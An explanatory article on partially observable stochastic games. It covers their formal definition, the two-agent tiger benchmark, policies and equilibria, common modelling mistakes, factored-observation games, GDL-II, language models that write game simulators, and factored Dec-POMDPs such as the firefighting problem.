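# Partially observable stochastic games: writing them compactly and solving them

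## What a partially observable stochastic game is

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act over a series of steps while each sees only part of the situation. Each agent receives its own observations and rewards, and the agents can be teammates, opponents or something in between, depending on how their rewards align. Examples include two robots pushing a box without a radio link, computers sharing a communication channel, and poker players. Some textbooks call the model a partially observable Markov game. The easiest way to learn it is to start with a single agent who sees everything and add the complications one at a time.

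### From one agent to several

In a Markov decision process (MDP), one agent acts in a world that is always in one of a set of states. At each step the agent sees the state s, picks an action a and collects a reward R(s, a). The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). That probability depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. The number of steps is the horizon. Since the agent sees the state and the past gives it no further useful information, a good plan only has to name an action for each state at each step.

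In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It gets an observation after each action, with probabilities that depend on the action and the resulting state. A noisy sensor may give a wrong reading, and a limited one may give the same reading in two states that call for different actions. Past observations matter because they carry information about the current state. The agent can use Bayes's rule to combine them into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and can then discard the history without choosing worse actions.

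A stochastic game has several agents and a state that they can all observe. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, and these actions together form a joint action. The joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives.

A POSG has hidden state and several agents at once. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2004), define it as a tuple ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩:

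- I is a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is a finite set of states. A state includes everything about the world that bears on what happens next, whether or not anyone can see it.
- b₀ is the initial state distribution, the probability of each state before anyone acts.
- Aᵢ is the finite set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action a.
- Oᵢ is the finite set of observations agent i can receive. One observation for each agent makes a joint observation o, of which agent i sees only its own part.
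- P gives the probability P(s′, o | s, a) that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and joint observation o.
- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward to agent i when the agents take joint action a in state s.

Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own rewards over the horizon. Many authors split P into a transition function and an observation function, P(s′, o | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | a, s′). The agents' observations can be correlated. For example, two microphones near the same fan may well fail together, and P can represent that. Some definitions rule this out. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, gives each agent a separate observation distribution and multiplies them. Policies depend only on actions and observations, so a modeller who wants an agent to learn from its reward has to include the reward in an observation.

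With one agent, the tuple is a POMDP. If all agents have the same reward function, it is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team; *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes this condition as R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ. If every observation reveals the state with certainty, the tuple is an ordinary stochastic game. Teammates rank all outcomes alike, so it makes sense to ask for the best joint plan. When rewards differ, a plan that suits one agent may hurt another, and the usual goal becomes a plan that no agent wants to depart from.

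### The two-agent tiger problem

Nair, Tambe and colleagues' *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003) adapted a well-known single-agent puzzle into a small team problem that has been a standard test ever since. Two agents stand in a corridor facing two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At every step, each agent either listens or opens one of the doors, then hears the tiger on the left or the right.

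If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the game resets: the tiger goes behind either door with probability 0.5, and both agents hear a random side. Play then continues until the horizon. An agent who was listening while its partner opened a door still hears one side or the other, so it cannot tell that the game has reset.

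Both agents receive the same reward, which makes the problem a Dec-POMDP. The agents are interchangeable, so six rows cover all nine joint actions:

| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, one opens right | −100 | −100 |

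Each agent that listens adds −1 to the team's reward and each that opens the treasure door adds 10, which accounts for the +9 and the +20. The team loses 100 when one agent meets the tiger alone but only 50 when both meet it together, so opening a door together is better than opening it alone, whichever door it is. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) reprints the benchmark file, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) gives the rewards in a three-by-three layout. The rewards in both match the 2003 table in every entry. However, in Karabulut and Braun's listing, the observation probabilities for a tiger on the right repeat those for a tiger on the left, which would make listening worthless. The correct rows mirror each other, as in the original.

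Suppose both agents listen once and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. By Bayes's rule the probability that the tiger is there is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

Its partner heard the same side if both heard correctly or both misheard, which has probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. Agent 1 is therefore less sure of what its partner heard than of where the tiger is, and the reward depends on both. If agent 1 knew that its partner would open the same door, the expected reward for opening would be 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. If the partner instead acts on what it heard, the two open different doors with probability 0.255, and the expected reward drops to 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175. Listening again has a reward of −2.

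### Histories and policies

An agent's history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received, for example (listen, hear left, listen, hear right). A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every history. Game theorists call it a strategy.

An agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation is enough to represent the policy. In one policy tree for three steps of the tiger problem, the agent listens, then listens again whatever it heard. If both sounds came from the same door, it opens the other door; otherwise, it listens a third time.

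A joint policy is one policy for each agent. Suppose both agents use this tree. By the third step, each has heard the correct side twice with probability 0.7225, the wrong side twice with probability 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. At that step, they both open the treasure door with probability 0.522, which adds 10.44 to the expected reward. One opens it while the other listens with probability 0.368, which adds 3.32. They open different doors with probability 0.033, which subtracts 3.25 at a reward of −100. The remaining cases subtract 1.32, leaving 9.19, and the two rounds of listening subtract 4. The joint policy is therefore worth 5.19, and no other does better over three steps. The number of joint policies grows so fast with the horizon that checking this by brute force soon becomes infeasible.

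Agents in a POSG have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they did or observed. An agent who remembered only the latest sound could not follow the tree above, because "left, left" and "right, left" would look the same to it. An agent can randomise by tossing a coin at each history or by drawing a whole policy tree at the start. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, drawing a tree at the start can reproduce any behaviour that coin tosses along the way produce. Suppose an agent listens and then, after either sound, opens the opposite door with probability one half and otherwise listens again. It could instead pick one of four trees with probability one quarter each: open after both sounds, only after "left", only after "right", or never. A partner or opponent would face the same odds either way. Bernstein and colleagues use Kuhn's result to prove that their algorithm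 for POSGs is correct.

### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A best response is the policy that gives an agent the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. The tiger problem with a horizon of one step is small enough to show every case. Nobody has heard anything yet, so averaging the two tiger positions gives the expected reward:

| | Partner listens | Partner opens left | Partner opens right |
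|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | −46 | −46 |
| Open left | −46 | −15 | −100 |
| Open right | −46 | −100 | −15 |

The best response is to listen if the partner listens, and to open the left door if the partner opens it. Opening the left door together gives an average reward of −15, while listening as the partner opens it gives −46.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others. The game in the table has three equilibria in which neither agent randomizes: both listen, both open left, and both open right. The last two are poor plans, but neither agent can improve them alone. In a team problem, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. The method Nair and colleagues proposed alongside the tiger problem improves one agent's policy at a time until no single change helps, so it always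 ends in an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one.

With two steps, a best response has to take sounds into account. Suppose the partner listens and then opens the door opposite the sound it heard. Agent 1 also listens and hears "left". Opening the right-hand door now gives −12.175, as above, and opening the left-hand door gives about −78. Listening again gives −7.5, because the partner opens alone and is correct 85% of the time. So agent 1's best response is to listen twice. If agent 1 always listens, the partner does better by listening at the second step too, which gives −2 instead of −7.5. Both agents then listen twice for a total of −4, the best any joint policy can achieve over two steps without shared sounds.

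Exploitability is defined for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A finite game of this kind has a value, which is the expected reward that the first player can guarantee and that the second can prevent the first from exceeding. A policy's exploitability is how much worse than this value it does against a best-responding opponent. The tiger problem becomes a zero-sum game if the rewards stay the same and the second agent tries to minimise them. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) converts two other team benchmarks in the same way for its experiments.

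In the one-step table, the first agent guarantees −46 by listening, and the second holds it to −46 by picking a door at random, so the value is −46. Always listening therefore has an exploitability of 0 for the first agent. If the first agent always opens left, the second can open right, which gives a reward of −100 and an exploitability of 54. If the second agent always opens left, the first can open left too and get −15, which gives the second an exploitability of 31. Researchers who study opponents usually use the purpose-built variants Adversarial Tiger and Competitive Tiger, which were still among the test games in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025).

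### Why the agents cannot share one belief

In a POMDP the belief replaces the history, and most solution methods depend on that. Two agents have no single belief that could replace their histories. After one round of listening, agent 1 may have heard "left" and assigned probability 0.85 to the left door, while agent 2 heard "right" and assigned 0.85 to the right door. Neither knows the other's belief. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) points out that the agents have no common signal on which to base their actions.

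A belief about the tiger is not enough even for one of the agents, because the reward also depends on what its partner will do, and that depends on what the partner has heard. Nair and colleagues deal with this by fixing the partner's policy. Agent 1 then faces an ordinary POMDP in which the hidden state is a pair: the tiger's position and the partner's observation history. After agent 1 has heard "left" once, its belief is:

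| Tiger | Partner heard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 |

The two rows with the tiger on the left sum to 0.85, and the two rows in which the partner heard "left" sum to 0.745. The table doubles in length with each additional sound the partner hears.

The method works only because the partner's policy is known. In most work on teams, a planner computes all the policies beforehand and gives them to the agents, who then know each other's policies but not each other's observations. Without that agreement, agent 1 has to guess how its partner reasons, while the partner is guessing how agent 1 reasons. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* gives this regress as the reason to use policy trees or similar structures rather than explicit beliefs. The interactive POMDP framework instead models agents'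 beliefs about each other's beliefs, and in practice cuts off the nesting at a chosen depth. A planner outside the game has an easier problem because it can track a joint distribution over states and all agents' histories, called the occupancy state.

Communication would remove the coordination problem but not the uncertainty about the world. If the two agents could compare sounds after one round, two matching sounds would raise their belief that the tiger is behind the indicated door to 0.97, and two conflicting sounds would return it to 0.5. The team could then open a door together whenever the sounds matched, though it would still meet the tiger in 3% of those openings. The best expected total reward over two steps would be about 10.8 instead of −4.

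### Where the model came from

Two lines of work from 1953 lead to the POSG. In Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), players choose simultaneously, and their choices affect the probabilities of the next state. Shapley proved that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Kuhn (1953) described games as trees and represented hidden information by grouping the positions that a player cannot tell apart. Any POSG with a finite horizon can be written as such a tree. Spaan (2007), in *Multiagent models for partially observable environments*, notes that players in a tree move in turns and the model is defined over the tree's nodes, while a POSG is defined over states of the world. For example, the tiger problem has two states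 at any horizon, but its tree grows as the horizon gets longer.

In the 1950s, the economist Jacob Marschak began studying teams whose members share a goal but hold different information, and he and Roy Radner developed this work into a theory of teams. Control engineers studied related problems of decentralised control. The models now standard in artificial intelligence date from 2000 to 2004. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman defined the Dec-POMDP in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), and Peshkin and colleagues used essentially the same model that year under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game". Pynadath and Tambe's multiagent team decision problem (2002), which Nair and colleagues used to formulate the tiger problem, is also nearly identical. In 2004 Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues gave each agent its own reward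 function and published the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for the resulting game.

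## Writing the model down

The 2004 definition of a POSG lists the parts of the model and leaves the modeller to decide what goes into each. Solvers do not detect mistakes in these choices. They return a good policy for the game as written, and the mistake shows up later as a value that is too high or behaviour that makes no sense in the intended game.

### Choices and typical mistakes

An agent is anything whose behaviour may change in response to the other agents' policies. Events with fixed odds, such as a card deal or a sensor fault, belong in the transition function. Game theorists often assign them to an extra "chance player" whose odds everyone knows. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) note in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* that a modeller can always merge this player back into the transition function, so the choice is a matter of convenience.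 Writing a real opponent into the transition function is a mistake. Suppose that, in the zero-sum version of the tiger problem, the second agent has always opened the left door, and the modeller builds that habit into the transition function. The first agent will then open left too, and a rival who notices can open right and bring the reward down to −100. A policy that does well against recorded behaviour but badly against opponents who adapt is a sign of this mistake.

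The state must contain everything about the past that affects what can happen next. In chess, it must include whose turn it is and whether each king may still castle, as well as the position of the pieces. Without castling rights, the same state would sometimes allow castling and sometimes not. In general, the state is missing something if the same state and joint action lead to different odds for what happens next, depending on how the game got there. Unnecessary variables don't cause this problem, but they make the model larger, which the next section covers.

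Each agent's observations should contain what that agent would learn, when it would learn it, and nothing more. A common mistake, especially in a program that has access to the whole state, is to leak the state through an observation. If both agents in the tiger problem received the tiger's true position, they would listen once and then open the treasure door, for −2 + 20 = 18 over two steps. The true optimum is −4, and even agents that shared what they heard would reach only about 10.8, so a solver that returns 18 is using a model that leaks the state. The list of legal moves can also leak information. In a version of noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's marks, a list that omits the occupied squares reveals the opponent's marks. A simple test for a card game is to swap the opponent's hidden cards, change nothing else, and check that the player's observation and legal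 moves stay the same.

In the standard tuple, observations arrive only after an action, so players choose their first action without observing anything. This suits the tiger problem, but card players see their hands before betting. If the model omits this initial observation, the resulting policy opens the same way with every hand. The usual fix is to add a dummy first step in which nobody acts and the cards are dealt.

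An agent sees rewards and other agents' actions only if the modeller includes them in its observations. If a poker model leaves the opponent's bets out of the observations, the player responds to a raise and a check in the same way. The opposite mistake, revealing something the model hides, often comes from learning code that feeds the agent the reward along with the observation. In the tiger problem, an agent that listened and then saw a reward of +9 or −101 would know that its partner had opened a door and that the game had reset. A team trained with this extra information may score above the exact optimum of the written model. Hidden rewards are realistic in some settings, as in Kovařík and colleagues' example of a thief who steals a wallet without looking inside.

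When agents move simultaneously, neither can react to the other's move, so a model that lists their moves in sequence must hide the earlier move from the later mover. For example, the one-step zero-sum tiger game has a value of −46, but if the first agent could see which door the second was opening, it would open the same one, and the value would rise to −15. In rock-paper-scissors, revealing the earlier move would let the later mover win every round. Where agents do take turns, the standard approach is to give the waiting agent a single dummy action, usually called "noop".

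The horizon determines which plans are worth starting. In the tiger problem, the best team never opens a door if the game lasts two steps. If it lasts three, the team listens twice and opens a door if the sounds agree. A horizon that is too short can therefore produce agents that gather information and never use it. If the game has no fixed end, the modeller can multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a win fifty moves away counts for about half a percent of its value, so the agent would prefer an immediate prize worth 1% as much.

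### Public and private observations

In poker, a player who sees a card face up on the table knows that her opponent sees it too. She also knows that he cannot see the cards in her hand. A POSG gives her both facts in a single observation and does not mark which part is which. Kovařík and colleagues keep the distinction in their *factored-observation stochastic game* (FOSG), which splits the observation function into one private part for each agent and one public part:

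O = (O_priv(1), …, O_priv(N), O_pub).

The model is a tuple ⟨N, W, p, w_init, A, T, R, O⟩, where N is the set of players, W is the set of world states, p gives the set of players who act in each state, w_init is an initial state in which nobody acts, A is the set of joint actions, T is the transition function, R gives the rewards and O gives the observations. Player i receives a private observation O_priv(i) and a public observation O_pub, and can tell them apart. The model covers both alternating and simultaneous moves, because p can return one player in some states and several in others.

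In the basic version, the old state, the joint action and the new state determine the observation, so any noise has to be part of the state. For the tiger problem, the state would record the tiger's position and whether each agent misheard. The sounds are private, and the public part of the observation is empty. If a bell rang whenever somebody opened a door, the bell would be a public observation, and both agents would know that the game had reset.

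Public information is narrower than common knowledge, which is whatever all agents know, know that the others know, and so on without end. Working out what is common knowledge can take long chains of reasoning about what others know. Information is public if everyone received it in a way that makes this obvious, such as a remark to the whole group or a piece moved on a board. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airport pickup. A traveller may know that a friend would gladly collect her, and the friend may know that she would like it, but unless they have talked about it she should probably take a taxi.

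Tracking public information is useful because it lets a solver break a game into pieces. In Kuhn poker, two players are each dealt one of three cards, and there is a single round of betting. There are six possible deals, so once the first player has bet, everyone knows that the game is in one of six histories. A second player who holds the queen can narrow these down to two, but the first player does not know that, so both have to reason about all six. Neither needs to think much about what would have followed a check. Kovařík and colleagues credit this kind of decomposition with breakthroughs in poker, in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in Dec-POMDPs. Hanabi is harder to fit into the model, because each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so a card can be public among all players but one. Kovařík and colleagues handle this with a separate observation for each subset of players.

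FOSGs are no more expressive than POSGs. A FOSG in which all observations are private and every agent acts in every state is already a POSG. Merging each agent's public and private observations turns any FOSG into a POSG in which the agents have the same information and choices. But a solver working from the POSG has to infer which information was public.

### From the game to a tree and back

A game tree, or extensive-form game, represents every possible course of play as a path from the root to a leaf. To unroll a FOSG into a tree, Kovařík and colleagues have players who act simultaneously choose one at a time, with no observation in between. A chance node then draws the next state and the observations. Each node stands for a complete history, including the hidden parts, so a state reachable in a hundred ways appears as a hundred nodes. An *information set* groups the nodes that one player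 cannot tell apart because her actions and observations are the same in all of them. The payoff at a leaf is the sum of the rewards along its path.

For the one-step tiger problem, the tree starts with a chance node for the tiger's position. Agent 1 has two nodes in one information set. Agent 2 has six nodes, also in one information set, because it knows neither the tiger's position nor agent 1's choice. The tree has 18 leaves with one step, 1,224 with two, and 83,232 with three. The number of information sets for agent 1 grows much more slowly. At the second step, agent 1 has 136 nodes but only six information sets, one for each combination of its three actions and two sounds.

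Kovařík and colleagues prove that a tree can be converted back to a FOSG if it has perfect recall and is *timeable*. A tree is timeable if every node can be given a time, at least one unit later than its parent's, so that all nodes in an information set have the same time. This is impossible if two players move in an unknown order and neither can tell who went first, because player 1's information set would have to come both before and after player 2's. It is also impossible if one player can take any number of turns between two moves of her opponent, for example by eating another cookie each time she rolls a six. Kovařík and colleagues regard such games as artefacts of the tree formalism, because real players can keep track of time. To convert a timeable tree, they add dummy chance moves wherever a node's time is more than one unit after its parent's, which makes the tree at most quadratically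 larger.

The conversion is not unique, though. A classical tree has information sets only for the player about to move. It does not record what the waiting players know or when they learned it, so games with quite different public information can have the same classical tree. Kovařík and colleagues give an example from limit Texas hold'em. One would expect 12 public states along a history in which both players make only the default bets, but the best earlier method of reconstructing public information from the tree gives five, which do not match the rounds of the game. Their version of the tree adds information sets for waiting players and groups positions by public information. If players have perfect recall and no group contains both a position and one that follows from it, these richer trees correspond to FOSGs without loss. Writing the FOSG first and deriving the tree from it is therefore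 safer.

### Tables and logic rules

The most direct way to write a model is as tables of numbers. The tiger problem needs 144 probabilities, one for each combination of two states, nine joint actions, two next states and four joint observations, plus 18 rewards. An exact solver can use the tables directly, but typing errors are hard to spot. In the faulty tiger listing described earlier, which repeats one set of observation probabilities, every row still sums to one. A solver would accept the file and return a policy in which both agents always listen, which earns −6 over three steps instead of 5.19. Tables also grow quickly with the number of variables and agents, which makes them impractical for a game like poker.

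A logic language can state a rule once for all the cases it covers. The Game Description Language (GDL) dates from 2005, when its designers created it for a competition between programs that play unfamiliar games. Its extension GDL-II handles chance and hidden information with two further keywords, "random" and "sees". Thielscher, in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal*, demonstrates it on the Monty Hall game, in which a candidate looks for a car behind one of three doors. The whole description takes about forty lines. In plain English, some of its rules are:

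- At step 1, the random player may hide the car behind any closed door, and the candidate may choose any closed door.
- At step 2, the random player may open a door that is closed, does not hide the car and is not the candidate's choice.
- If the random player opens door d, the candidate sees d.
- A car that is behind a door stays there.
- At the end, the candidate gets 100 if the car is behind the chosen door and 0 otherwise.

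A state is the set of facts that are currently true, including the step number. Without the step number, the random player could hide the car a second time. Only one rule uses "sees", so a reader can easily check that the candidate never learns where the car is.

The random player picks each of its legal moves with equal probability. To get unequal odds, the modeller gives several moves the same result. For a coin that shows heads one time in three, Thielscher uses three moves, two of which give tails. The sounds in the tiger problem would take 400 moves: 289 in which both agents hear correctly, 51 for each of the two cases in which only one mishears, and 9 in which both do.

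Thielscher proves that every GDL-II game that always ends corresponds to a finite game tree, and that GDL-II can describe every finite game tree. To build the tree, he turns each run of the game into a path, with simultaneous moves as successive nodes. Two runs share an information set for a player if that player made the same moves and saw the same things in both.

The other half of the proof starts from an arbitrary tree and uses one fact for each node, such as "the game is at node 17". Each child of that node becomes a numbered move, and a rule makes the child's fact true when the player picks that number. Chance nodes use duplicate moves to represent probabilities, so the proof assumes that all probabilities are fractions. A "sees" rule can show a player an arbitrary label for her information set, which reproduces any grouping of nodes. Thielscher writes this out for one player plus chance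 and calls the general case tedious but straightforward. A description built this way has several rules for every node and is no shorter than the tree. Descriptions can be much shorter when the game has regular rules, as in chess, which takes only a few kilobytes.

### Programs, and language models that write them

A third way is to write a program that simulates the game. Most large test games now exist in this form, many of them in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and solvers. An OpenSpiel game must supply functions that return the player to move, the legal actions, the result of an action, the probabilities at a chance node, whether the game is over, the payoffs, and what a given player knows. Many planners for games with hidden information need one more function, which takes what a player has seen and samples a complete history consistent with it. A solver can build the exact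 game tree if the program lists the probabilities at every chance node, but if the program only draws samples, the user is limited to sampling methods.

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write these programs. The best results are very good on the openly visible rules. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes generating C++ games from Wikipedia articles, with compiler errors returned to the model for up to 100 rounds of repair. The group first tested the method on 38 games with human-written OpenSpiel versions, including chess, backgammon, Kuhn poker and liar's dice, and kept the existing code out of the prompt. They compared the legal moves in the two versions in every state reached in 10,000 playouts. All 38 programs passed, and they also passed tests of whether the games end and whether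 payoffs favour a particular seat. The group then generated 360 more games, 166 of them with hidden information, but had no reference versions to compare these against. The model's training data may also have included code for famous games, so the perfect score may not carry over to obscure ones.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, dealt with the training problem by inventing four of their ten test games. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules and five recorded games of random play, turned the recordings into unit tests, and sent failures back to the model, for up to 500 calls. All five games with full information came out correct. For the games with hidden information, they tested the programs on 10,000 fresh transitions:

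| Game | Predictions correct | Sampled histories that fit | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure to gin rummy's multi-stage scoring. They give its prediction accuracy as 79% in the text, slightly higher than in their table.

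These programs had an advantage because the recordings included the hidden state. In a harder version, the model was given only one player's actions and observations. The share of sampled histories that fit then fell to 67% for bargaining and below 10% for gin rummy, though it stayed above 95% for Leduc poker and Quadranto. The measure is also lenient, because it tests whether a sampled history could have produced what the player saw and ignores how likely that history is. In the tiger problem, a function that always put the tiger on the left would pass, because every sound is possible wherever the tiger is. An agent that relied on it would be certain the right-hand door was safe and open it. Even a program with accurate rules can lead to poor play, as the section on testing discusses.

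*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that takes likelihood into account to learn models with one agent. Given a task description, a fixed format for states and ten demonstrations without hidden states, a language model writes programs for the initial state, transitions, observations and rewards. The method runs many simulated copies of the hidden state through the recorded actions and favours programs whose predicted observations come close to the real ones. On grid-navigation tasks it did about as well as a method that sees the hidden states, but in a Blocks World puzzle it won 60% of episodes against that method's 100%. Six, Panse and colleagues traced much of the gap to the rule for what the gripper does at the end of the row, which the demonstrations did not determine. When they sent the same request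 fifty times, the language model wrote an exactly correct Blocks World program 36% of the time, so the programs need checking and revising. In the Lava navigation task, a single call to the language model led to wins in 8% of episodes, and the full procedure in 83%.

Smaller models and simpler prompts also fail on hidden information. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) asked OpenAI models to write the tree itself. When prompted only with examples, the models often got the information sets wrong. Deng and colleagues then added a first stage in which the model works out only the information sets, and a loop that returns error messages. With both additions, the best model produced correct trees for all 18 of their games. The trees were small. Lehrach and colleagues counted at most 25 decision nodes in each.

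Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 23 games and tested it on seven others. Training raised its average score from 47% to 53%, while the older and larger GPT-4o scored 67%. On the part of the test that samples a hidden history and replays it, the small model scored 5% and GPT-4o 14%. Some generated programs contained a comment that the sampling function was too difficult, followed by a placeholder. Both models are far behind the current frontier, so the gap between the parts of the test is more informative than the scores.

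Some of these tests would miss an observation that leaks hidden state. The test by Lehrach and colleagues would catch the leak, because it compares the observations a program predicts with the recorded ones, and extra information would show up as a mismatch. Serapio and colleagues say their checks do not look for leaks. Li and colleagues ran four checks on their 38 games, covering moves, the course of play, termination and payoffs, but not what each player sees, so a poker program that showed each player the opponent's hand could pass all four.

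## Making the model smaller by using its structure

The tiger problem fits in a table of 144 probabilities because it has only two states and two agents. If each of n agents has |A| actions and |O| observations, the table for P(s′, o | s, a) has

|S| × |A|ⁿ × |S| × |O|ⁿ

entries. Each extra agent multiplies the tiger table by six, so ten agents would need about 242 million entries. The number of states usually grows too. One more yes-or-no fact in the state doubles |S| and quadruples the table.

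Few real problems need all these numbers. For example, a robot's position after a move depends on where it was and what it did, but rarely on a robot in another building. Writing such structure into the model can often make it much smaller, but a smaller model is not always easier to solve.

### Writing the state as a list of variables

A factored model describes the state as a list of variables and gives each variable its own small probability table. The usual notation is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram with the variables at one step on the left and at the next step on the right. An arrow runs to each variable from everything that directly affects it, and the variable's table needs rows only for the combinations of values those influences can take. The probability of a whole next state is the product of one entry from each table. The reward is a sum of local rewards, each of which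 depends on a few variables and actions.

The standard example comes from Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs*. A team of n firefighters works on a row of n + 1 houses. Agent i can go to house i or house i + 1 at each step. Each house has a fire level, which here is 0, 1 or 2 and starts out random. The rules are:

- If nobody is at a burning house, its level rises by one with probability 0.8 if a neighbouring house is burning and 0.4 if not.
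- A house that is not burning can catch fire only from a burning neighbour, with probability 0.8.
- One firefighter lowers the level by one, with certainty if no neighbour is burning and with probability 0.6 otherwise. Two firefighters together put the fire out.
- Each agent sees flames or no flames at the house it went to. It sees flames with probability 0.2 at level 0, 0.5 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 2.
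- The team loses one point per fire level per house at every step.

With four agents there are five houses and 3⁵ = 243 states. The agents have 2⁴ = 16 joint actions, so the full transition table has 243 × 16 × 243 = 944,784 entries. In factored form, the next level of house 1 depends on the current levels of houses 1 and 2 and on the action of agent 1, the only agent who can go there. That takes 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 entries, and house 5 also takes 54. The next level of each of the three middle houses depends on three levels and two agents' actions, which takes 27 × 4 × 3 = 324 entries per house. The factored transition model therefore has 1,080 entries. Adding the observations brings the full table to 15,116,544 entries and the factored model to 1,224.

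| Firefighters | States | Full transition table | Factored transition tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 52,488 | 756 |
| 4 | 243 | 944,784 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 177,147 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3,024 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 3 × 10¹²⁶ | 32,184 |

The factored version keeps all the information in the full model. Suppose the levels are (1, 2, 0, 1, 0), agents 1 and 2 go to house 2, and agents 3 and 4 go to house 4. The fire at house 1 gets worse with probability 0.8, the fire at house 2 goes out with probability 1, house 3 catches fire with probability 0.8, the fire at house 4 goes out with probability 1, and house 5 does not catch fire with probability 0.2. The probability that the next levels are (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) is the product of these, 0.128, and the reward is −3.

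Any Dec-POMDP can take this form, but the savings depend on how many arrows point at each variable, because a table grows exponentially with that number. If all 100 firefighters could reach house 1, its table would have more than 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The tiger problem gains almost nothing, because its one state variable and each agent's observation depend on both agents' actions. Separate observation tables assume that the agents' errors are independent. If the same fan makes two microphones fail together, the model needs an extra state variable for the fan.

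Researchers still test methods on the firefighting problem. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) includes it among its benchmarks, and *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the row of homes with an arbitrary map of which firefighter can reach which home.

### Why a compact model can have a large value function

Besides the model, a planner needs a value function, which gives the expected reward still to come from each situation. At the last step, a sum of local rewards leads to a sum of equally local values, with one small table per house. The reward for house 1 depends on houses 1 and 2 and on agent 1, and no rewards follow.

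With two steps left, the value for house 1 also includes its fire level one step later. That depends on the level of house 2 after the current step, which depends in turn on house 3 and on agent 2. Each further step back adds another house and another agent. For four firefighters whose future policies are fixed, the dependencies are:

| Steps left | Value for house 1 depends on | Value for house 3 depends on |
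|---|---|---|
| 1 | Houses 1–2, agent 1 | Houses 2–4, agents 2–3 |
| 2 | Houses 1–3, agents 1–2 | All houses and agents |
| 3 | Houses 1–4, agents 1–3 | All houses and agents |
| 4 | All houses and agents | All houses and agents |

A fire at house 5 can affect house 1 within four steps. Suppose only house 5 is burning, and the agents go to houses 1, 3, 3 and 5 at the first and third steps and to houses 2, 2, 4 and 4 at the second and fourth. The fire can then spread to houses 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, because each is empty when its neighbour is burning. It reaches house 1 at the fourth step with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. This is a bad plan, but an exact planner has to evaluate such plans before it can reject them.

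The value function therefore remains a sum with one term per house, as Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues proved in 2008, but with enough steps left, each term is as large as the whole problem. Hidden information makes the terms larger still, because agent 2's actions depend on what it has seen, so a term that involves agent 2 also involves its history.

Structure at the last step still helps, because that step has the most histories and requires most of the computation. With three firefighters and a horizon of four, each agent has seen one of eight observation sequences by the last step, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for that step, and the team has about 16.8 million combinations. Because agents 1 and 3 cannot reach the same house, the planner can find the best rule for each of them separately for each of agent 2's 256 rules, which takes about 131,000 comparisons in total. In the 2008 experiment,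 this method cut the time for an optimal solution from 4,834 seconds to 12.67. At horizons of two and three, the extra bookkeeping made it slower than the plain method.

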